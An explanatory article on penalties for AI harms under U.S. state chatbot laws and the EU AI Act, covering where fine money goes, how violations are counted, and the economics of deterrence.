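# Penalties for AI harms: how large they are, where the money goes, and what that does to incentives

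## What is a penalty for, and who can receive the money?

A penalty for an AI harm is money that a company must pay for breaking a law on how its AI system may treat people. The lawmakers who write such a law decide how much the company pays, and they can also decide who gets the money. New York did so in a 2025 law on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a lasting, human-like relationship with a user. Under the law's penalty clause, *Enforcement* (New York State Senate, 2025), all fines go into a suicide prevention fund. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which bans companion features that are unsafe for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Its text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), has no rule on where the fines go.

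Both laws apply to providers, meaning companies that offer an AI system to the public (New York's statutes call them "operators"). A $1 million payment costs a provider the same under either law, but the laws differ in where the money goes.

### Kinds of payment

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of large payments by companies, which differ in what determines the amount and who normally gets the money. News reports often call them all fines.

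Suppose a provider offers a companion chatbot with a feature that the law forbids, and the chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. The family has paid $240 in subscription fees and spends $30,000 on the child's treatment. The provider has made $2 million in profit from the forbidden feature across all its users. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000.

| Payment | What sets the amount | Amount in the example | Who normally receives it |
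|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A statute, usually with a maximum | Up to $500,000 | The state |
| Damages | The victim's loss | $30,000, plus a sum for the child's suffering | The victim |
| Punitive damages | How badly the wrongdoer behaved | An extra sum that a judge or jury chooses | The victim |
| Restitution | What the wrongdoer took from the victim | $240 | The victim |
| Disgorgement | The wrongdoer's profit from the violation | $2 million | The victims, or sometimes the state |
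| Negotiated settlement | An agreement between the two sides | Whatever they agree | Whoever they agree should have it |

The state can usually collect a civil penalty without proving that anyone lost money. A criminal fine also goes to the state, but a court can order one only after a conviction.

*Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on securities fraud, explains how damages differ from restitution and disgorgement. Courts measure damages by the plaintiff's loss, and they aim to put the plaintiff where he or she would have been without the wrong. They measure restitution and disgorgement by the defendant's gain. A victim can therefore claim a wrongdoer's profit without having lost any money, but can recover only the net profit, not total revenue.

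Courts have used the terms "restitution" and "disgorgement" loosely. New York's 2026 law lists them separately. Restitution covers money or property that the provider obtained through the violation, and disgorgement covers the provider's profits or gains. Disgorgement under this law can also include destroying unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, so a provider could lose part of its product as well as its profit.

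Who gets paid depends largely on who brings the case. The first draft of the 2026 law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), let injured people sue for damages and punitive damages, and separately let the state attorney general seek civil penalties. Legislators later removed the provision letting injured people sue. Hochul signed the amended bill, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The signed law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can still ask a court for damages and restitution but is not required to pass that money on to the injured users. The law does not stop a family from bringing an ordinary injury lawsuit, where any damages would go to the family.

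Disgorgement is the hardest payment to classify because its recipient has changed over time. From the 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets, persuaded courts to make fraudsters give up their profits. The SEC later began sending much of this money to the US Treasury. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that disgorgement in this form had become a civil penalty, partly because of where the money went. In 2020 the Court held that the SEC must return such gains to wronged investors. Congress then gave the SEC a new disgorgement power, which the SEC argues lets it keep the money for the government again. The Court left that question open in 2026.

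A negotiated settlement is a contract that ends a case, usually before a judge or jury has decided it. It can combine any of the other kinds of payment. The two sides bargain over the total, and often over what each payment is called and who receives it, so a company might agree to pay for a programme that a court could not have ordered.

### Possible destinations

Once a government has collected the money, the main question is who decides how to spend it. There are five common answers.

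The **general fund** is the pool of public money that a legislature can spend on anything. Federal civil penalties generally go there, as David Vladeck, a law professor who once ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in Marketplace's *Where does money collected from corporate fines go?* (2022). Kathleen Engel, a law professor at Suffolk University, told the same programme that state fines usually go into a general fund too, so if a state law has no rule on where the money goes, it most likely goes there.

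**A special fund** is a separate public account for money that the law reserves, or earmarks, for a stated purpose. For example, money in New York's suicide prevention fund goes to the state's Office of Mental Health for suicide prevention, education and awareness (New York State Senate, *Suicide prevention fund*, 2025). States create these accounts readily. The New York State Senate's *Funds of the State* lists one for research on the disease ALS, one for hazardous waste and one for the Eighth Air Force Historical Society.

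Congress can earmark money in several ways, according to *Federal Fees, Fines, and Penalties* (2016), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It can dedicate money to a programme but require a further vote before anyone spends it, or it can let the agency spend the money without another vote. Requiring a vote every year gives legislators a regular chance to check the spending. Standing permission lets the agency react faster when conditions change, although Congress can still limit the spending in any given year. A programme's funding can therefore be much more certain under one law than under another with the same stated purpose.

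**The enforcing agency's own budget.** Some federal agencies can keep part of the penalties they collect to pay for more enforcement. The FTC could not when Vladeck worked there. He told Marketplace that the FTC sent the Treasury more in civil penalties than Congress gave it to spend, and that this was frustrating for an underfunded agency.

The SEC can put civil penalties into a fund that repays harmed investors, or send them to the Treasury's general fund or a fund that helps pay whistleblower rewards. The FTC uses money from its cases for refunds where it can. It may send any leftover money to the Treasury, or the full amount if there is too little to give each person a meaningful refund. Refunds work best when the agency can identify the victims and calculate what each one lost. That is fairly easy for customers who paid a false charge, and much harder for people whose mental health got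 worse after months of conversation with a chatbot.

**A named service.** The money can go to one particular service, such as a crisis line that people in distress can call or text. This is narrower than a special fund. New York's 2025 law requires providers to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services such as the 988 hotline, but the fines go to the wider prevention fund rather than directly to the hotline (AGORA's copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025).

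Penalty money that goes to a special fund or a named service may help people in situations like the victims' without helping the victims themselves. For example, part of the money from federal penalties on nursing homes goes back to the states where the penalties arose, and the states may spend it on activities that improve residents' care or quality of life. By then, a resident who suffered from the neglect may have died or moved away.

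### The federal default

The starting point for federal money is a nineteenth-century rule that lawyers call the Miscellaneous Receipts Act. The current version is section 3302(b) in the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* (2022). Officials who receive money for the government, from any source, must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable and "without deduction for any charge or claim". Those who disobey can lose their posts.

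The rule exists mainly to protect Congress's control over public spending, as GAO's *U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, Department of the Interior* (2022) explains. If agencies could spend whatever they collected, they could grow without Congress approving the money.

Congress can make exceptions by statute. According to the same GAO decision, the agency that supervises national banks could keep the rent from property it leased out because a statute allowed it. No statute let the Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation keep the proceeds of a cattle sale, so it broke the rule when it failed to hand them over. The name of a payment does not create an exception either. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2006), GAO decided that a federal agency had to send restitution ordered by a court to the general fund.

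Exceptions are common. Federal agencies collected more than $83 billion in fines and penalties between 2010 and 2015, according to *Report Summarizes Agency-Imposed Fines and Penalties*, a notice about a House of Representatives report. Some of this money went to the general fund, some went to other agencies, and the collecting agencies kept some.

The act binds only federal officials. State legislatures write their own rules, so New York's lawmakers could direct the fines to suicide prevention with a single sentence in 2025 and omit it in 2026.

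### Deterrence and repair

A payment by a company can serve two aims. The first is deterrence, since the prospect of losing money should persuade companies to obey the law. The second is repair, which requires the money to be used to make good the harm or reduce its continuing effects. GAO describes civil penalties as a way to punish serious violators, deter future violations and enforce policy. These purposes don't include repair, and a penalty can achieve all three even if the money goes to an unrelated use.

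The logic of deterrence is a simple comparison. Let *G* be the profit from breaking the law, *F* the size of the penalty, and *p* the probability that the company will actually have to pay it. The product *p × F* is the expected penalty. A company that cares only about money will obey when

*p × F > G*

In the invented example, *G* was $2 million and *F* was at most $500,000. If the provider has a one in ten chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, and breaking the law is very profitable. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to change the decision. Engel likewise told Marketplace that a penalty may fail to deter if the company can earn more by disobeying. Engel added that companies may also fear for their reputations, which the formula leaves out.

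This comparison does not depend on where the money goes. A purely profit-minded company would treat a $20 million penalty the same way whether the money paid for crisis counsellors or road repairs.

The amount needed for repair depends on the harm. The family in the example needs $30,000 for treatment, and a crisis line needs enough to pay its staff. Neither amount has a fixed relation to the provider's profit or the statutory maximum. A penalty large enough to deter could be many times the cost of repair. But if the harm is severe and the violation earned little, a penalty that deters could still leave most of the damage unpaid for.

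The two aims also differ in timing. A crisis line has to pay its counsellors every month, while penalties arrive irregularly and often years after the harm. If deterrence worked completely, no provider would break the law and no money would arrive, but the crisis line would still need funding because people become suicidal for many reasons besides chatbots.

How much a company pays and what the money is for are thus separate choices. A legislature could set a penalty high enough to deter, put the proceeds in the general fund, and pay for suicide prevention out of ordinary taxes. It could also earmark the proceeds for that purpose, as New York did in 2025. An earmark might win public support for larger penalties and bring help to people who would otherwise get none. It might also tempt legislators to cut the service's regular budget once the penalty money arrives, which economists call supplantation,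 or leave the service dependent on companies continuing to break the law. The difficulty is working out when an earmark makes a penalty work better and when it makes it work worse.

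## How large are the penalties that AI companies face?

The size of a penalty, *F* in the comparison above, rarely appears in a statute as one number. Most AI laws set a sum and a unit of violation, which is whatever a court counts when it multiplies that sum: a day, a child, a message from the chatbot. The most that a company could owe is

*F = s × n*

where *s* is the sum in the statute and *n* is the number of units. News reports usually give only *s*, but for a large provider *n* matters far more. New York and California have both chosen $15,000 as the top sum in a law on companion chatbots. For the same year of wrongdoing, a provider with 100,000 young users could owe about $5.5 million under the New York law and $1.5 billion under the Californian one, because the first multiplies by days and the second by children.

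### Days

New York's 2025 law on AI companions, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect that November. Providers must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. If a provider fails in either duty, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $15,000 "per day for a violation", according to AGORA's copy of the law.

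Lawyers could read that phrase in two ways. On the first reading, a provider with no protocol commits one violation that continues until it has one. The penalty for a year would be at most 365 × $15,000, or $5.475 million. A provider that also left out the reminders would have broken two duties and could owe twice as much. On the second reading, every user is a separate violation, because the statute makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion "to a user" without a protocol. A provider with 100,000 users could then owe $1.5 billion for a single day and $547.5 billion for a year. A court would probably prefer the first reading, if only because the second would produce penalties that no company could pay.

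The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2026), a bill that senators introduced in January 2026, has clearer wording. An amended version would allow "civil penalties up to fifteen thousand dollars ($15,000) per day". It omits the words "for a violation", so the penalty is hard to read as a separate daily sum for each user. The bill borrows most of New York's definitions, adds a duty to respond when a user talks of harming someone else, and would take effect on 1 January 2027.

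A daily penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, not on how many people it reaches. On the simple reading, a provider owes the same $5.475 million for a year-long violation whether it has 300 young users or 30 million.

### Violations and breaches

New York's second law, Article 48, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans providing "unsafe AI companion features" to a user and lists twelve kinds, from outputs that flatter the user to outputs that promote suicide (New York State Senate). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 "per violation", but the statute does not define a violation. A court could count one violation for the whole product, one for each user, or one for each unlawful message. For a provider with 100,000 young users, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the court counted by product and $2.5 billion if it counted by user. If it counted by message, the maximum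 would depend on how many unlawful messages those users received, and could be far larger.

Adult users may add to the count as well. A provider can offer the listed features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to check the user's age. A provider that checks nobody's age therefore breaks the law with every New Yorker who uses the feature, including adults.

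A provider could also lose more than the $25,000. The law sets no maximum on damages, restitution or disgorgement, and losing an algorithm could cost a provider more than the penalties do. A court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law permits, if they purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability and the arrangement would stop the state from recovering what the law allows.

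The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions. Its penalties would also apply per offence, but they would be higher, at up to $100,000 each.

Laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, also set penalties per violation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A developer that fails to do so can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, passed the legislature with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million.

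These breaches happen in a company's own paperwork and procedures, so there are few to count. A developer that never publishes its safety plan has arguably committed one violation, even if hundreds of millions of people use its model. These laws also would not normally apply to a chatbot that harmed one child, because legislators wrote them for much larger disasters.

### Children and injured users

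California legislators tied their largest chatbot penalties to the number of children. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", in September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Providers that allow child users must, among other things, turn off push notifications by default, limit a child to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or expressing romantic interest in the child.

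According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 "per affected child for each negligent violation" and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. A violation that was neither negligent nor intentional carries no civil penalty, though the attorney general can still ask a court to order the provider to stop.

The formula multiplies the penalty by the number of affected children and the number of violations. A provider that carelessly left push notifications on and ignored the daily limit has broken two duties, so with 100,000 affected children it could face $1 billion instead of $500 million. The law does not define an "affected" child. Suppose a provider has 100,000 child users, its chatbot encouraged 1,000 of them to harm themselves, and a court finds the violation intentional. If all 100,000 count as affected, because the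 provider exposed them all to the same faulty safeguards, the maximum penalty is $1.5 billion. If only the 1,000 count, it is $15 million. The outcome of a lawsuit under this law is likely to depend as much on that definition as on the conduct itself.

Children and their parents can also sue under SB 1119, but only for breaches of certain duties and only for actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The law sets no minimum award. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes an earlier version that would have let both prosecutors and families seek punitive damages. Legislators removed those damages before the governor signed the bill.

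California's older chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). It lets anyone injured by a provider's violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The $1,000 minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over an injury that is real but hard to value in dollars, such as a week of distress after a conversation about suicide.

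The total under SB 243 depends on how many people sue. The minimum awards would come to $100,000 if 100 injured users each sued over one violation, and $100 million if 100,000 did. Many injured users will never know that the provider broke a rule, and others will not want to describe their mental health in court. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a whole group, could greatly increase the number of claims, but only if a court accepts that the members' injuries are similar enough to try together.

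The two Californian laws apply together, because remedies under SB 1119 add to those under other laws. However, SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special duties towards users whom the provider knows to be minors with its own longer list. SB 243, the older law, keeps its suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages.

### Outputs and consumers

Colorado came close to adopting the most severe way of counting violations. In the spring of 2026, its legislature considered a bill on "conversational" AI services that initially set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. According to Bill Sponsor's *Colorado House Bill 1263* (2026), which summarises the version that passed the House, representatives raised the penalty to $5,000 and made every unlawful output a separate violation. A chatbot that sent one teenager 200 forbidden messages could have cost its provider $1 million.

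Descriptions of the Colorado law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026 give different penalties, some $5,000 per violation and others $20,000. The official documents suggest why. A fiscal note of 4 May, Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026), still listed a civil penalty of up to $5,000. The Senate then amended the bill. The legislature's summary of the signed act, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists no penalty. The final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), also lists no penalty and predicts no new revenue for the state. Legislators therefore seem to have removed the bill's own penalty, along with the rule about outputs, in its last days.

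The chatbot act still carries a penalty. The attorney general's page, Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, describes it as an addition to section 17 of the state's Consumer Protection Act. Anyone who violates any provision of the Consumer Protection Act's first article can owe up to $20,000 per violation, and each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the chatbot bill, also gave the figure of $20,000 per violation, "with no cap on total liability", when the governor signed it. The $20,000 figure is therefore better supported for the law as it stands.

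The unit used to count violations probably matters more than the increase from $5,000 to $20,000. If each of 100,000 minors received ten unlawful messages, the House version would have allowed $5 billion in penalties, while the signed law would allow $2 billion if each minor is counted once. With one unlawful message per minor, the House version would have allowed $500 million. Counting by minor therefore makes the signed law harsher on a provider whose chatbot sends each minor few unlawful messages and more lenient on one whose chatbot sends many. A court might still treat each conversation as a "transaction", which would bring the total closer to one based on the number of outputs.

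### A share of turnover

The European Union's AI Act caps fines without defining a unit of violation. It sets each maximum as both a fixed sum and a share of the company's worldwide annual revenue in the previous financial year. For most companies, the higher of the two applies.

| Breach | Fixed limit | Turnover limit |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned AI practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Breaking most other duties, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | €15 million | 3% |
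| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% |

These limits come from Article 99, which national authorities enforce. Article 101 separately lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind the large chatbots, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

A companion chatbot could fall under any of the first three limits. One banned practice is exploiting people's age-related vulnerabilities in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A provider whose chatbot did that to children would face the 7% limit.

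For the first two kinds of breach, the two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 7% of that is €35 million and 3% is €15 million. Above that level the percentage applies, so the maximum grows with the company. Below it the fixed sum applies, which could ruin a small company. Article 99 therefore limits fines for smaller firms, including start-ups, to the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €140,000 for a banned practice, instead of the €35 million the ordinary rule would allow.

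### The same breach under every law

The table compares a provider that has $50 billion in annual revenue and reaches 100,000 minors in the jurisdiction with a small provider that has $2 million in revenue and reaches 300 minors. Each figure is the maximum penalty for breaking a single duty for a full year.

| Law and method of counting | Maximum per unit | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|---|
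| New York Article 47, one violation per day | $15,000 | $5.475 million | $5.475 million |
| Rhode Island S 2195 (bill), per day | $15,000 | $5.475 million | $5.475 million |
| New York Article 48, one violation in total | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| New York Article 48, one violation per minor | $25,000 | $2.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| California SB 1119, per child, negligent | $5,000 | $500 million | $1.5 million |
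| California SB 1119, per child, intentional | $15,000 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 million |
| California SB 243, if every minor is injured and sues for the minimum | $1,000 | $100 million | $300,000 |
| Colorado Consumer Protection Act, per consumer | $20,000 | $2 billion | $6 million |
| Colorado bill as the House passed it (not law), ten outputs per minor | $5,000 | $5 billion | $15 million |
| California SB 53, one breach | $1 million | $1 million | Not covered |
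| New York RAISE Act, first breach | $1 million | $1 million | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, most duties | 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $60,000 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover | $3.5 billion | $140,000 |

The penalty per unit is a poor guide to the total penalty. The two laws with the largest fixed sum, $1 million, produce some of the smallest totals for the large provider, while the House's $5,000 per output produces the largest.

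For a year-long violation, a penalty of $15,000 per day is higher than a penalty of $15,000 per child if fewer than 365 children are affected, and lower if more are. New York's daily maximum adds up to $5.475 million over a year. For the small provider, that is more than California's maximum for an intentional violation and almost three times the provider's annual revenue. The large provider takes in that amount in just under an hour.

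The EU maximum, by contrast, is the same share of revenue for both companies, however many children are harmed. A provider with $50 billion in revenue could face a $3.5 billion fine for a banned practice that harmed 50 children. A court or regulator would not normally go that far, but the maximum allows it.

The large provider might not come under all these laws, because their definitions of a chatbot differ. New York's Article 47 applies only to systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and the provider of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product qualifies. New York's Article 48 covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation. Its similar exemption is only for systems that cannot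 respond on other topics, so the law seems to cover a general-purpose assistant that will talk about anything. California's definition requires a system that can meet a user's social needs, and Colorado's requires a service that the public can use and that mainly simulates human conversation. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore be exempt from Article 47 but exposed to very large penalties under Article 48.

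If a product falls under several laws, the penalties add up. In New York, Article 48 leaves Article 47 in force, so a provider could owe both a daily penalty and a penalty per violation for the same companion app. It could also owe separate penalties in California and Colorado for its users there.

### What keeps the totals below the maximum

All these figures are maximums. The New York and Californian statutes allow penalties "up to" or of "not more than" a given sum, so a judge can choose any lower amount. New York's two laws and SB 1119 don't list what the judge should weigh, but some other laws do. Colorado's antitrust statute requires courts to consider the number of consumers affected, whether the company acted wilfully or hid what it did, and whether the penalty will deter a company of its size and wealth (FindLaw, *§ 6-4-113. Civil penalties*, 2025). The EU's AI Act has a similar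 list, which includes the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the company's size.

Judges can set the amount per violation below the legal maximum, but the total can still be very large when there are many violations. California, for example, sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under consumer laws that allow up to $2,500 per violation. The trial judge counted more than 270,000 violations and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court threw out some of the violations and reduced the penalty to $302 million.

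Legislators can also directly limit how many violations add to the penalty. In 2018, Colorado's consumer protection law allowed $2,000 per violation but no more than $500,000 for any related series, according to LegalFix's *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018). A company reached that limit at its 250th affected consumer, and further consumers added nothing to the penalty. The legislature has since raised the amount per violation tenfold and dropped the general limit. For the large provider in the table, the maximum rose from $500,000 to $2 billion, mostly because the limit was removed.

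A cure period, a set time for a company to fix a violation before the state may sue, can reduce the penalty to nothing. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies 60 days after a written notice from the attorney general. Its highest penalties, up to $200,000 each, apply to violations that a company cannot cure. New York's Articles 47 and 48 and California's SB 1119 have no cure period. A cure period suits a violation such as a missing website notice, but it makes less sense when a chatbot has already encouraged a child to self-harm, since a later software update cannot undo that.

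The last limit is the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "excessive fines". In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 without making the report the law required, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that it could not, because a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of a defendant's offense". Bajakajian had earned the money lawfully and was carrying it to repay a debt. His failure to report it did little harm, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

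*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that the Excessive Fines Clause binds the states, so it also protects providers against excessive penalties under New York, Californian and Colorado law. The test is vague and leaves legislatures a good deal of room, as the Court said in *Bajakajian* that they have the first say over how severely to punish an offence. California's highest court made the test more specific in a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, when it told judges to weigh the company's culpability, the relation between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar laws, and the company's ability to pay.

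Those factors affect the units in the table differently. A penalty per child grows with the number of children affected, so the total stays roughly in line with the harm, and a prosecutor could defend $1.5 billion as $15,000 for each of 100,000 children. A penalty per output grows with the number of outputs, so two providers that do similar harm to the same number of children could face totals that differ many times over. The reading that produces $547.5 billion in New York, more than ten times the provider's revenue, would almost certainly fail. Ability to pay favours the state against large companies, because a sum that would be ruinous, and perhaps unconstitutional, for a start-up may be acceptable for a provider with $50 billion in revenue.

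The clause does not normally limit damages in private lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that it does not apply when the government neither brought the case nor shares in the award. A provider facing 100,000 claims for $1,000 each under SB 243 would have to rely on the constitutional right to due process. Courts have long used that right to strike down statutory awards wholly out of proportion to the wrong, but only rarely.

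## Do flat penalty caps deter large companies?

The clearest flat cap in the AI laws is New York's $15,000 per day, or $5.475 million for a full year. A provider with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in 58 minutes. This comparison doesn't show whether the cap would deter the provider, because a company that weighs costs against benefits will compare the penalty with the extra profit from the violation. That profit could be much larger or much smaller than an hour's revenue.

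### The expected penalty and the multiplier

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and money in another way. By this reasoning, a company will obey only if the expected penalty, *p × F* (the probability of a penalty times its size), exceeds the gain from breaking the law, *G*. The gain includes money saved by not complying, such as the cost of safety staff, and revenue the company would lose by switching a feature off.

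Some violations are accidents, so a company that neglects safety does not always break the law. Stafford (2005), *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, includes this in a model of hazardous-waste rules. In the model, a facility complies only if compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by two probabilities: that neglect leads to a violation, and that regulators discover it. Suppose a provider could save $400,000 a year by not testing whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. Without the tests, the chatbot has a 50% chance of breaking the law that year, and if it does, the state has a 10% chance of finding out and winning a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $250,000, so the provider saves money by skipping the tests. Doubling either the penalty or the state's chance of winning it would raise the expected penalty to $500,000, which is more than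 the tests cost.

How large should the penalty be? One approach is to make the company bear the whole harm, *H*, that it causes. The expected penalty must then equal the harm, so *p × F = H*, and therefore

*F = H / p*

Economists call 1/*p* the multiplier, where *p* is the chance that the company pays a penalty. The multiplier is 2 if that chance is 50%, and 100 if it is 1%. If a violation does $3 million of harm and the state wins a penalty in one case out of ten, the right penalty is $30 million. A $3 million penalty would cost the company only $300,000 on average, so it could ignore the other $2.7 million of harm.

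Polinsky and Shavell (1998) used this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily make a wrongdoer pay more than the victim's loss only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, ordinary damages would be $3 million and punitive damages the remaining $27 million. If the wrongdoer was certain to be held liable, punitive damages would be zero, however rich the wrongdoer was.

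A penalty of *H/p* does not always stop the violation. If a company gains $5 million by doing $3 million of harm, it will break the law and pay. In Becker's model, this result is acceptable because the gain is larger than the harm, just as an economist might accept some pollution from a useful factory that pays for the damage. Most people would not accept it when the harm is to a suicidal child. A legislature that wants to stop the conduct altogether has to base the penalty on the company's gain and set it above *G/p*, which is $50 million here. Becker reached a similar conclusion for offences that always do more harm than good. He argued that if enforcement cost nothing, the state should set punishments high enough to eliminate them.

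The multiplier also requires courts to estimate *p* in each case. Craswell (1999) showed in *Deterrence and Damages* that *H/p* is generally the wrong amount if courts apply one average multiplier to every case or always impose the same fine. Suppose a provider does $10 million of harm and has a 10% chance of paying, so courts multiply the harm by ten and the expected penalty is $10 million. Better safeguards would cut the harm to $8 million and the chance of paying to 8%. With the same multiplier, the penalty would fall to $80 million and the expected penalty to $6.4 million. The provider would save $3.6 million by preventing $2 million of harm, so it might spend too much on safeguards, and a lower multiplier would be better.

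A constant fine can make a provider's incentive to prevent harm too weak or too strong. Suppose the fine is always $100 million, and safeguards that prevent $2 million of harm reduce the chance of paying it from 10% to 9%. The provider saves $1 million in expected fines, so its incentive is too weak. If the chance fell to 5% instead, the provider would save $5 million, and its incentive would be too strong.

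Governments have a reason to prefer large penalties over frequent ones. Investigations and court cases cost money, but a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. In Becker's model, if offenders care only about the average amount they pay, the state could reduce its costs by catching very few of them and imposing very large fines on those few. In practice, a court might refuse to impose a penalty a hundred times larger than the harm, the Eighth Amendment might forbid it, or the company might be unable to pay. A low cap prevents the state from making up for weak enforcement, because it cannot raise *F* when *p* is small.

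### When size matters

The formula *H/p* does not include the company's size. Becker concluded that the best fine depends on the harm and on the cost of enforcement, "and not at all on the economic positions of offenders". He thought fines should depend on income only if the aim was vengeance or inflicting pain. Polinsky and Shavell likewise saw a tension between deterrence and the weight American courts give to a defendant's wealth when awarding punitive damages. More than a century before Becker, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had argued instead that a fine should take a set share of the offender's fortune.

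Suppose two providers each have 300 young users. One has $50 billion in revenue, mostly from other products, and the other has $2 million. Each could earn an extra $2 a year from each young user, or $600 in total, by leaving out a reminder the law requires. A possible penalty of $5.475 million should deter both. The larger company could easily afford the penalty, but it would have no reason to risk millions of dollars for $600 a year.

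The result changes if the large provider also has more young users. The table assumes that every provider gains $2 per young user from a year-long violation and faces a 10% chance that a court imposes the maximum penalty.

| Young users | Gain from the violation | Expected penalty at $15,000 per day | Expected penalty at $5,000 per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $600 | $547,500 | $150,000 |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $547,500 | $50 million |
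| 10 million | $20 million | $547,500 | $5 billion |

The expected daily penalty stays the same while the gain grows with the number of young users, so the violation becomes profitable above 273,750 young users. The penalty per child, by contrast, is 250 times the gain at every size, so that cap deters a large provider as well as a small one. Flat caps therefore fail against some large companies, but only when the gain or the harm increases with the number of users and the cap does not.

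The provider with 10 million young users earns about $55,000 a day from this violation, so it would make more money by continuing even if it were certain to pay $15,000 a day. A daily penalty is supposed to work best once the state has found the violation, because every further day adds to the total. Yet even then, only a provider with fewer than about 2.7 million young users would have a financial reason to stop.

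Calculating the penalty from the harm gives a similar result. Suppose one young user in 1,000 suffers $20,000 of harm, an average of $20 per young user. If the provider has a 10% chance of paying, the right penalty is $200 per young user. New York's yearly maximum equals that amount for a provider with 27,375 young users. It is too low for providers with more and higher than necessary for those with fewer. A maximum that is too high causes less trouble than one that is too low, because a judge can always impose less. A California judge could choose $200 per child instead of $5,000, but a New York judge could not go above the daily maximum.

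A flat cap can be adequate for one duty in a law and inadequate for another, because only some duties cost about the same for every provider. Writing a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts might take $400,000 of staff time whether the product has 100,000 users or 100 million, so an expected penalty of $547,500 would be enough to make any provider write one. The same penalty might not be enough to make a large provider remind users every three hours that a chatbot is not human. If the reminders make users spend less time with the chatbot, the lost revenue would grow with the number of users.

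Fixed caps on the penalty for a single violation have the same weakness as daily caps. By skipping a step in its published safety plan, a developer of very large models might be able to release a model several weeks earlier than its competitors. It could gain far more than $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation under California's SB 53.

### Fines based on turnover

The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by setting the maximum penalty as a share of worldwide revenue. A regulator can find a company's revenue in its accounts, but may never learn how much the company earned from one forbidden feature or how many users the feature harmed. If a chatbot becomes popular, its provider's revenue, the gain from a violation and the harm will usually rise together. Legislators also do not have to update the maximum as companies grow.

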